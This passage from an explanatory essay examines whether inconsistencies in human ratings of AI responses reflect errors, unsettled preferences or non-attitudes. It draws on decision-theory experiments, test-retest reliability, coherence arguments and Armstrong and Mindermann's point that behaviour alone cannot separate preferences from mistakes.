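Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles that pass their test, even if a person moves between rankings. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and that the relation between speed and strength is the same on every occasion. The professor, for example, chooses B over A only on Wednesdays, when B is the nearest of the three places and A the farthest. That is her easiest comparison of the day, so it should be her quickest. B would then win among her fastest choices,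 and the test would correctly report no settled preference for A over B. The same holds for the other two pairs. But if she answered equally quickly every day, A would beat B at every time limit, and the test would report a settled cycle that she doesn't have.

### Where the methods disagree

The three methods treat a change of answer differently. Suppose a person chooses A over B and, ten minutes later, B over A. Birnbaum assumes that her preference did not change in so short a time, so one answer was a slip. Regenwetter and colleagues' model has no slips, so it attributes the change to her ranking the options differently the second time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for one underlying preference and use how long she takes to answer to decide whether they can infer it from the data. The same set of answers can therefore imply many errors under one method and none under another.

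Regenwetter and colleagues assume transitivity unless the data clearly contradict it, while Ranyard and colleagues compare transitive models with ones that predict cycles. They point out that for five of Tversky's eight students, a transitive model and a cyclic one both fit the choices well. Failing to reject transitivity is therefore weak evidence for it. Earlier analyses of four repetitions of Tversky's experiment weighed the evidence for and against each model, and found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of participants. Such violations could still come from unequal error rates, as Birnbaum's example shows.

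The choice of method does not explain the whole disagreement. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in three experiments analysed with the method Regenwetter and colleagues recommended. People's preferences were much more often transitive when the display made it easier to evaluate each option as a whole. This fits Tversky's account, in which cycles arise when people compare options one attribute at a time. It also suggests that what looks like a settled cyclic preference is partly due to how the experimenter presents the choice.

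The evidence suggests that some people have settled cyclic preferences, but that slips and changing preferences are more common. The estimates probably exaggerate how often settled cycles occur in ordinary choices, because researchers designed most of these gambles to produce cycles.

### What a test of AI raters would need

These percentages can't be applied to people who rate AI responses, because a gamble has a few numbers that people can compare directly, while two responses may differ in accuracy, tone, length and much else. Raters could still follow a rule like Tversky's. A rater might pick the more accurate response when the difference is obvious and the better-written one otherwise. She could then choose a series of better-written responses, each slightly less accurate than the last, and end with one that she would reject in favour of the first.

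To apply the true-and-error model, researchers would need three responses to the same prompt and raters who compare all three pairs twice in one session. Raters should see other comparisons between the repeats, and half of the repeats should reverse the order of the responses. Letting raters report a tie would keep indifference from looking like a slip, but the model would then have to allow for more than two possible answers per question. Repeating a single pair after several days, as in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, cannot reveal a cycle and gives preferences time to change.

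Such a study would also need many raters. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 raters have a settled cycle among three responses, and everyone has an error rate of 0.20, the simple estimate from that retest. About eight of the 30 would report the same cycle both times, but so would about 17 of the other 970, through slips alone. With an error rate of 0.10, about 16 of the 30 and six of the 970 would do so. Researchers could still detect the settled cycles by comparing the total with the number expected from slips, but they often couldn't tell which raters had them.

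Response times would be harder to use. The two reanalysed experiments repeated each pair at least 20 times, and a rater would soon recognise the same two paragraphs. Longer responses also take longer to read, whatever the rater thinks of them. Researchers could use very short responses, or start timing only after the rater has finished reading, but they would first have to check that she decides faster when her preference is stronger.

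## Whether raters regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes

A person whose settled preferences form a cycle (she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A) can report them accurately. A common reply is that nobody ought to have such preferences, so she has still made a mistake somewhere. One could support this reply by arguing that cyclic preferences are irrational, or by showing people their own contradictions and seeing whether they want to correct them.

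### The money pump

In the best-known argument against cyclic preferences, a trader exploits them. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she owns A. The trader offers her C in exchange for A and a small fee, and she accepts because she prefers C. For the same reason, she then trades C and a second fee for B, and B and a third fee for A. She owns A again but has paid three fees, and the trader can start over.

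The argument has four premises:

1. If she prefers one option to another, she will pay some small fee to swap them.
2. She decides on each trade by comparing only the two options involved, and her preferences stay the same throughout.
3. She ends with what she had at the start and less money, which she herself considers worse.
4. Preferences are irrational if they lead someone into a certain loss that she could have avoided by keeping what she had.

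The second premise fails if she knows in advance that the trader will make these three offers and will leave if she refuses one. She can then work out that if she accepts B, she will also accept the last offer and end up with A. She would rather keep C, so she accepts only the first offer and pays one fee for something she prefers. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a trader who keeps coming back with new offers can exploit even someone who plans ahead like this.

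Regret is another reason to doubt the second premise. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give an example with three gambles, in which a single draw decides what each would pay:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| G | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| H | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A person who hates regret may choose G over F, to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She may choose H over G, to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9. But she may also choose F over H, to avoid getting €9 when she could have had €24. In an earlier experiment with half these amounts in pounds, 21 of 100 people made this same cycle of choices.

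How much she would regret choosing H depends on what she gave up for it. Once the trader has shown her all three gambles, she could regret missing any of them, so her preferences between pairs may no longer guide her trades. Herweg and colleagues note that theorists disagree about whether it is rational to avoid regret in this way.

The first premise fails if the rater has no preference between the options. One response may be accurate but cold and another kind but vague, and she may think neither is better without thinking them equally good. If she did think them equally good, she should prefer the accurate one once a typo in it is corrected, but she may still be unable to choose. If the rating form requires a choice, her choices can form a cycle even though she has no preferences between the responses, and she would have no reason to pay the trader's fees. She could still end up with a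 worse response than she started with if she swapped the corrected response for the kind one, then the kind one for the uncorrected one.

### Describing the options more finely

A third objection is that an apparent cycle may contain more options than it seems to. The philosopher John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), describes a man called Maurice who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains.

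Staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative was mountaineering. If staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering are two different options, Maurice's preferences form a ranking. From best to worst, the options are staying at home instead of visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

Any rater could defend intransitive choices by saying that response C next to A is a different option from response C next to B, and transitivity would then rule out nothing. Broome avoids this by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The fact that one choice would be cowardly may be such a difference, but a response's place on the left of the screen is not. Transitivity can therefore be used to identify a mistake only after someone has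 judged which differences could justify a preference.

Whether a response counts as the same option when a rater sees it in two different pairs depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. A long response may look padded next to a concise one and thorough next to a careless one. If the rater is supposed to report her reaction to each pair, the long response is arguably a different option in each. But people who use a chatbot usually see one response at a time, so a developer who wants to know which response would serve them best has good reason to treat the long response as the same option in both pairs.

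Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows only that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that a rater misreported hers. To count her cycle as an error, we have to change the target from the preference she has to the one she would have after careful thought. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) targets the preferences a person would hold after full deliberation and without errors of reasoning, and tries to get closer to them by showing people their contradictions and letting them reconsider.

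### Showing people their contradictions

Tversky had tried something similar in his 1969 study of cycles. Benjamin and colleagues recount that his students often made intransitive choices but endorsed transitivity when he pointed this out. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) ran a full experiment on this idea with 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, who chose between gambles for real money.

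Participants first decided whether to let each of six standard rules choose for them. For example, someone who accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C, while someone who declined it would choose between A and C herself. Two of the other rules also matter for raters. Under "consistency", a person who chooses one option over another always does so. Under "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a person who picks an option from a set of three also picks it when only one of the other two is available.

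Nielsen and Rehbeck included control rules that reversed the standard ones, to test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. The control for transitivity was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%.

Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. They violated accepted rules 30% of the time and declined rules 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the researchers showed each participant every conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

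| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity alone (41) | Control rules (124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Did both, or made changes that still broke the rule | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| Changed nothing | 37% | 17% | 33% |

Participants resolved 277 of the 468 conflicts with standard rules, and in 218 of these (79%) they changed their choices. With the control rules, they changed their choices in only 25 of 69 resolved conflicts (36%). The 79% excludes the 191 conflicts with standard rules that participants left unresolved. They changed their choices to fit a standard rule in 47% of all conflicts with standard rules, so the experiment does not show that people regard four fifths of their violations as mistakes.

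It is unclear what the unresolved conflicts mean. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some participants were tired. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost a dollar, people accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

The consistency rule is the closest to a test-retest check. 85% of participants accepted it, and in 79% of the 52 conflicts they changed their choices to fit it. Nobody simply dropped the rule. These results are hard to reconcile with Agranov and Ortoleva's finding that most people who switched between announced repeats did so on purpose. Perhaps people endorse consistency in principle but still like to vary their answers when they face the same gamble three times in a row.

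### Which rules people want to follow

The combined figures may hide differences between the rules. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time and gave each person equal weight, however many violations they had made. It found that participants were clearly more likely to change their choices for a standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The comparison for consistency had little chance of detecting a difference, because there were only seven conflicts with the control rule.

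Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people that tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Of these, 78% accepted the rule, but 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both, which suggests a good deal of confusion or carelessness. People who had accepted the standard rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it for 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control rule. This effect was much smaller than in the laboratory, and people left most violations unchanged.

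Herweg and colleagues tested transitivity and three other rules on 237 people, mainly students, in Bonn and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They classed a violation as a mistake if the person corrected their choices and endorsed the rule in the end, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and did not endorse it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these definitions were intentional, and the figure for transitivity was 73%.

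### Why the studies disagree about transitivity

Among the transitivity conflicts that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants resolved, people changed their choices in about 27 and dropped the rule in only two. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap:

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose violations counted | Only people who had first accepted the rule | Everyone |
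| Other rules on offer | Opposite and meaningless rules | None |
| Gambles | Chosen to provoke violations | Chosen so that regret could be a reason to violate the rule |
| What people reviewed | One conflict at a time | All their choices related to a rule, including those that followed it |
| Name for a rule | "Rule" | "Choice assistant" |

Herweg and colleagues tested the first difference with their own data by counting only people who had accepted transitivity at the start. The intentional share fell from 73% to 43%, so much of the disagreement comes from whether to count people who never wanted to follow the rule.

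Leaving them out makes violations look more like mistakes, but including them may overstate how many violations were intentional. In about 71% of the patterns that Herweg and colleagues classified as intentional, across all four rules, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed that decision. Some of these people may have rejected the rule, but others may have preferred to make their own choices or not bothered to change anything.

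Regret probably isn't the main reason for the intentional violations. Herweg and colleagues also showed their gambles to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format. This format does not show which prizes would occur together, so people cannot tell what they would have won by choosing differently. Yet 45% of these people violated transitivity at least once, compared with 28% in the main experiment, and 83% of the clear violations were intentional.

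That leaves a gap between 43% and roughly 7% (two of 29) among people who had accepted transitivity. The choice of gambles may explain part of it. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others. Anyone who violated transitivity there had probably not been paying attention and could easily see the mistake afterwards. The nonsensical control rules may also have made the standard ones look more sensible. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, and 29 conflicts are too few for a precise comparison.

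### Insight or deference

A person who changes her answer may have realised what she prefers, or she may think that the experimenter wants her to be consistent. The control rules make little sense, so they give some idea of how often people go along with a rule for poor reasons. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit a control rule in 20% of conflicts. Those who had accepted both a standard rule and its opposite, the control, changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 40% of conflicts and the control in 19%. Because this compares the same people, the difference would not arise just because people who accept control rules are more compliant than the rest. Deference or confusion alone would not explain it either.

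For harder rules, the evidence suggests that people don't reliably regard their inconsistencies as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online experiment with 500 people on the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two gambles should stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. People who scored below average on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the axiom as to drop it, while high scorers did each about equally often. If these revisions came mainly from understanding the axiom, we would expect the high scorers to favour it more.

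Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about retirement investments, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later to do it again. When these returning students saw two of their choices that contradicted each other, they made them consistent 46% of the time, but when they saw two that already agreed, they changed them only 1.9% of the time. People therefore don't revise their choices merely because someone asks them to reconsider. However, the screen also told the students whether their choices agreed, so this comparison can't rule out that they revised contradictory choices to look consistent.

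The same students removed 73% of their cycles, but the procedure made that easy. The researchers said that they could not work out a ranking of the options from the students' choices so far, and asked whether the students would like to provide one. Students who agreed could enter only a ranking, which eliminated the cycle. Those who declined said more often that they didn't know what they preferred (46%) than that the options were equally good (15%), which fits the idea that some options are incomparable. Before making any choices, 54% of the students had said that they could imagine feeling like a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

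Most of the cycles also came back. Students averaged 1.1 cycles out of a possible three at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end, and 0.8 at the start of the second. However, their revised choices agreed slightly more across the two sessions than their initial choices did (72% compared with 68%). We would not expect this if the revisions were arbitrary, so some of the changes probably reflected insight.

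The students' own explanations suggest that a revision does not always correct an error. When they revised choices that conflicted between two presentations, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rule. The difference matters for counting errors, because someone whose wishes have changed may have reported them accurately both times. About 1% said that they had answered as they thought the experimenters wanted, though people who do this may not admit or notice it.

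None of these experiments involved AI responses. In a similar test for raters, researchers could show them two of their own contradictory verdicts, let them keep both or withdraw one, and repeat the comparison some weeks later without a reminder. If a rater's correction reflected insight, the verdict she kept should predict her later answer better than the one she withdrew.

### Whether there was a preference to misreport

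A rater can't misreport a preference that she doesn't have. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions in repeated interviews. On several issues the answers matched so poorly that many people seemed to be responding almost at random. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion, and such answers became known as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to RLHF and cite later research suggesting that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

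Unstable answers alone do not prove that someone has no opinion. Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, argued in 1975 that Converse's results also fit people with stable opinions who were answering vague questions. A rater's test-retest disagreement is similarly ambiguous, because either indifference or slips can produce it.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a case between these two. In a 1995 article he argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. A rater who is thinking about tone on Monday and accuracy on Thursday may form a different preference each day. Both verdicts can then be accurate reports of what she preferred when asked.

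Ghafouri and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by sorting the 44 contradictions they had found in repeated PRISM scores into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Did the rater misreport a preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A stock reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | No, she had none |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Not necessarily |
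| Measurement artefact, such as inattention | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Probably |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 | Unclear |

If this classification is right, only about a tenth of these large contradictions are good evidence that someone misreported a preference. The percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences.

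The classification also depends heavily on whether the researchers thought someone could plausibly have a preference about the content of an exchange. The average difference in scores was similar in the two main categories, at 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The researchers classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 exchanges that involved opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues see this pattern as support for their categories, but it partly reflects the criterion they used to sort the exchanges.

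Even the greeting scores can be read in other ways. At the start of a PRISM conversation, people scored replies from several models side by side. A rater might have given a stock greeting 100 when the other replies were worse and 10 when one was much friendlier. Her scores would then reflect how the greeting compared with the other replies, and Broome's question about when two options are really the same would apply.

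What the scores are meant to measure also matters here. One case classed as a non-attitude involves an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find. The same person scored it 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. She may have had no feelings about geocaching. But if her scores were meant to measure how good the explanation was, at least one must be off by 37 points or more, because they differ by 74.

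Developers could test for non-attitudes more directly by letting raters say that they have no opinion, as distinct from rating two responses as equally good. According to the survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the pattern of answers. If most of the raters who had contradicted themselves chose that option, non-attitudes would be a more likely explanation than slips. This matters for what a developer does next, because asking a rater the same question several more times helps to average out her slips but can't reveal a preference she doesn't have.

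## Why consistent judgments can still be wrong

A rater can judge every pair of responses consistently and still get every verdict wrong. For example, she might misread the form and think 1 is the best score when it is the worst. Her answers would match on a retest, stay the same when the responses were shown in the opposite order, and form a single ranking, but that ranking would be reversed.

### Reversing every verdict

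Reversing every verdict in a set of comparisons doesn't change how many contradictions it contains. Repeated answers agree or conflict just as they did before, a ranking becomes the opposite ranking, and a cycle becomes a cycle in the other direction. But, leaving ties aside, every right verdict becomes wrong and vice versa. If a perfectly consistent rater is right on 95% of pairs, a rater who gives the opposite verdicts is just as consistent but right on only 5%.

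Consistency tests can therefore show that a rater made at least a certain number of errors, but greater consistency raises the maximum number she could have made. The rater in the earlier example, who changed 32% of her answers on a retest, could have been wrong at most 84% of the time, while a rater who never contradicts herself could be wrong every time.

The calculations in earlier sections avoided this problem by assuming that raters are right more often than not. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the verdicts alone can't support it, because they are equally consistent with raters being usually wrong.

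A logical link between questions can sometimes limit how many of a person's consistent answers are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses the example of how many novels George Eliot wrote. If she wrote more than six, she also wrote more than five. Someone who answers yes to "more than five" and no to "more than six" can be wrong on at most one question, because if both answers were wrong, Eliot would have written more than six novels but not more than five. But someone who answers yes to both questions, or no to both, is also consistent and could be wrong on both.

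### How reliability limits validity

The same limit appears when raters give scores instead of choosing between responses. Classical test theory, which Birnbaum traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman's work in 1904, divides each score x into two parts:

x = T + E

T is the part that recurs whenever the rater scores the same response, and E is noise. Psychologists call T the "true score", but it includes any systematic error. If the noise is independent of T and varies independently from one occasion to the next, the correlation between two rounds of scores is

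reliability = variance of T / variance of x

Validity is the correlation between the scores and the target. If the noise is also unrelated to the target, then

validity = √reliability × correlation between T and the target

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. A rater with a reliability of 0.64 can have a validity of at most 0.8. This limit is higher than the reliability because reliability is the correlation between two noisy scores from a test and retest, while validity is the correlation between one noisy score and a noise-free target.

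Reliability sets no lower limit on validity, as four imaginary raters show:

| Rater | Reliability | Correlation between T and the target | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the right quality, with a lot of noise | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Judges partly by something else, with less noise | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Judges only by length, which is unrelated to quality here | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges the right quality but has the scale upside down | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

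The least reliable of the four raters has the highest validity. Averaging a rater's repeated scores reduces only noise. If the rater with a reliability of 0.64 scored everything four times, her average scores would have a reliability of 0.88, but their validity would rise only from 0.40 to 0.47. Validity would never exceed 0.5, however many times she repeated the task.

The ceiling is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. If raters remember their earlier scores, the estimate is too high, and so is the ceiling. If their opinions change between the two rounds, the estimate is too low, and the scores from each round may be more valid than the formula allows. Errors that are the same for every response also don't affect correlation. A rater who scores every response 15 points too high can have a validity of 1 even though all her scores are wrong. This does no harm if researchers use the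 scores only to rank responses.

### When removing a contradiction must help

The best case for consistency comes from probability judgments. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. These are incoherent, because the probabilities of two outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility must add up to 1. A common way to score such judgments is to take the squared distance of each probability from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. Whether or not it rains, her total error is

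(1 − 0.6)² + 0.6² = 0.52

If she had said 0.5 and 0.5, her error would have been 0.50 either way. She could therefore have known in advance, without any information about the weather, that a different answer would be more accurate.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti and others proved that, for squared error and a wide family of similar measures, every incoherent set of probabilities has a larger error than some coherent set, whatever happens. This is never true of a coherent set. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce made accuracy the basis for judging probabilities and used this kind of result to argue that people should be coherent. Unlike the money pump, his argument does not depend on anyone losing money.

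The guarantee applies only to some coherent forecasts. Those certain to beat a forecast of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain all put the probability of rain between about 0.49 and 0.51. A forecast of 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain is also coherent. Its error is 0.02 if it rains but 1.62 if it stays dry, about three times that of the incoherent forecast. Over many days, its average error is lower only if rain falls on more than 69% of them. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, quotes a similar example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which someone gives a coin a 0.9 probability of landing heads and 0.1 of landing tails. If the coin is fair, this coherent judgment has an average error of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for giving each side 0.6.

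A repair that is certain to help may also be worse than one that follows the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, who imagine a trick coin with a known 0.7 chance of landing heads. Someone correctly gives heads a probability of 0.7 but gives tails 0.6. Every judgment that is certain to beat hers changes the 0.7, even though she has evidence for it. The coherent ones put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57. Keeping 0.7 for heads and lowering tails to 0.3 is the obvious correction, and it has an average error of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for her original judgment and about 0.47 for 0.55 and 0.45. But it isn't certain to help, because it does worse than the original if the coin lands tails. She can tell that one of her probabilities has to change because they must add up to 1, but she needs the evidence about the coin to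 tell which one.

By the theorem, a rater whose verdicts form a cycle can be sure of improving her accuracy by being less certain, but not by switching to a ranking. Suppose she is certain that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If there is a true ranking, one or two of these verdicts are wrong, so the squared errors add up to 1 or 2. If she had given each verdict a probability of two thirds, they would have added up to 0.67 or 1.00 respectively. But if she switches to the ranking A, B, C and the truth is C, B, A, she goes from two errors to three. No correction is therefore certain to help when she can only pick a winner from each pair.

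The theorem also assumes that the truth does not depend on the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mind-reader who controls whether some claim is true. He makes it true if you give it a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.1. Otherwise, he chooses the outcome that makes you inaccurate. The incoherent pair has an error of 0.05, while every coherent pair has an error of at least 0.50. Forecasts don't affect the weather, but if people form some of their preferences while answering, a rater's verdict may affect the preference it is supposed to report.

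### Whether coherence makes truth more likely

Philosophers have also asked the broader question of whether a set of beliefs is more likely to be true if it fits together well. Olsson (2002) points out in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a good novel can fit together very well and still be fiction. He also retells a detective story that Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used in 1994 to argue that fitting together well does not make beliefs more likely to be true.

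A detective believes that Mr. Dunnit had a motive for a murder and that several credible witnesses saw him commit it. She also believes that another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. Then she finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together better, but the probability that all of them are true has gone down, because she has added a belief that could be false.

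Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replies that people want their beliefs to be true, which is a different goal from having a system that is true as a whole. The same distinction applies to raters. If each of a rater's verdicts has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 35% for ten verdicts and 12% for twenty, but she is no less accurate for having answered more questions.

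The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave a stronger argument for coherence in 1946. He argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they would be unlikely to all tell the same false one by chance. He added that each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence is enough, even if the reports have no credibility of their own.

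Olsson proved that Lewis was right, provided that "independent" means that once we know whether the claim is true, one report tells us nothing about the other. The table shows this for raters who judge which of two responses is factually correct, when each response is equally likely to be the correct one:

| Each rater's chance of being right | Probability that one rater's answer is right | If two agree | If five agree |
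|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

When raters are only guessing, their agreement is no evidence that their answer is correct, however many of them agree. If raters are wrong more often than right, agreement makes their shared answer less likely to be correct.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose a witness picks out one of ten equally likely suspects and is right 20% of the time, with the wrong choices spread evenly over the other nine. If two such witnesses independently name the same suspect, the probability that they are right is 36%, and with three it is 56%. Raters who choose between two responses have only one way to be wrong, so all those who err choose the same response.

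These results depend on judgments being at least partly independent. Suppose the second of two raters copies the first half of the time, and both are otherwise right 60% of the time. Their agreement then raises the probability that their shared answer is right from 0.60 to only 0.63, compared with 0.69 if they worked independently. If the second rater always copies, the probability stays at 0.60. One rater's repeated judgments can be even less independent than those of two raters who sometimes talk to each other. If she misunderstood a question on Monday and still misunderstands it on Thursday, repeating her answer adds little evidence that it is right.

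According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Michael Huemer published the first proof of this kind in 1997 but later rejected its definitions. He showed that under weaker definitions of independence and of having no initial credibility, agreement can raise the probability of a claim, but he did not show that it must.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, later proved more general negative results. No measure of coherence based only on how probable the claims are, separately and together, can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. This holds even when other things are equal, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*. One reason is that the effect of agreement depends on how reliable the sources are. Of two sets of reports, one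 may be more probable when the sources are poor and the other when they are good. A measure based only on the claims cannot account for this.

### Adding stronger requirements

If repeated questions and cycles miss so many errors, researchers can add stricter tests. Two participants in Birnbaum's study of 22 people show what this can achieve. In each of 30 sessions, he included two choices in which one gamble was plainly better. A marble drawn from an urn decided the prize in dollars, and each colour was equally likely:

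| Choice | Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | Worse | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Better | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Worse | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Both participants chose the worse gamble 60 times out of 60. On the ordinary choices, they gave the same answer to repeated questions 99% of the time, and their preferences were almost perfectly transitive. A researcher who checked only retest agreement and transitivity would have ranked them among the best participants. To detect the problem, Birnbaum had to test for dominance, the requirement that people choose a gamble that never pays less than the alternative and sometimes pays more.

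Three other participants chose the worse gamble more than half the time. All five generally preferred gambles whose prizes varied less, and in both of these choices the worse gamble varied less. Birnbaum suggests that they looked for the safer gamble without comparing the prizes colour by colour. He later added choices in which the safer gamble was the better one, and students who favoured safe gambles chose the worse gamble less often in those. He estimated that 45% and 28% of these students truly preferred the worse gamble when it was the safer one, but only 12% and 6% did when it was the riskier one.

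Even here, calling the choices errors requires an assumption about what people want. Someone might prefer a guaranteed $8 because she likes to know what she will get. That could explain the first choice but not the second, where neither gamble offers a guaranteed amount. To explain the second choice, she would also have to like a narrow range of prizes enough to give up money whichever marble came out. It is hard to believe that anyone has this preference, but no rule of logic excludes it.

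Every requirement rests on some assumption about the target, and stricter requirements generally need more specific ones:

| Requirement | Assumption about the target | An error that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer to a repeated question | It has not changed | Always choosing the longer response |
| The same answer in either order | It does not depend on position | Always choosing the longer response |
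| Verdicts that form one ranking | It can be placed on a single scale | Ranking responses by length |
| Choosing an option that is better in every way | Which features matter, and which direction is better | Giving the features the wrong importance |
| The known right answer on selected questions | What the right answer is | Any error on the other questions |

Unlike the requirements above it in the table, dominance specifies which option is better. If Birnbaum's participants had reversed all their judgments, they would have been just as transitive, but anyone who had always satisfied dominance would now always violate it. Dominance distinguishes the original judgments from the reversed ones because it assumes that more money is better.

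Developers could run a similar test with AI responses by adding three false sentences to a good response and asking raters to compare the two versions. A rater who always chose the longer response would fail every time. The test assumes that accuracy matters and that the added sentences have no redeeming value. It works like a small answer key, since whoever creates the pair decides in advance which response is better. It also covers only easy cases, so a rater who passes may still be wrong when one response is more accurate and the other is clearer.

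### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof explains why researchers cannot avoid such assumptions by collecting more choices. They describe a person's behaviour as the result of two hidden things. One is a reward function R, which gives what she wants. The other is a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and slips:

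behaviour = p(R)

For any reward function, some planner would produce a person's behaviour, so an observer who sees only that behaviour cannot rule out any account of what she wants, even with a complete record of what she does in every situation.

This includes a formal version of the upside-down rater. Let −R be the opposite of her wants, and let −p be a planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

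(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A rater who wants good responses and usually picks them makes the same choices as one who wants bad responses but usually picks good ones by mistake.

One might hope to choose between such accounts by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an account. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code, so the two accounts above are about equally simple. Three other accounts are close to the simplest possible:

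- She wants exactly what she chooses and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she chooses and is always mistaken.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

A realistic account would have to specify, for example, how much she cares about accuracy, how much length misleads her and how her judgment changes when she is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would take a longer program, so a preference for simplicity would favour the unrealistic accounts. They support this last step with informal arguments and present it as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account was the shortest, but they would already have to know which account was right.

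If an AI system acts on a reward function chosen only because it fits someone's behaviour, she could lose at least half as much as she would in the worst possible case.

However, people often agree when they judge one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

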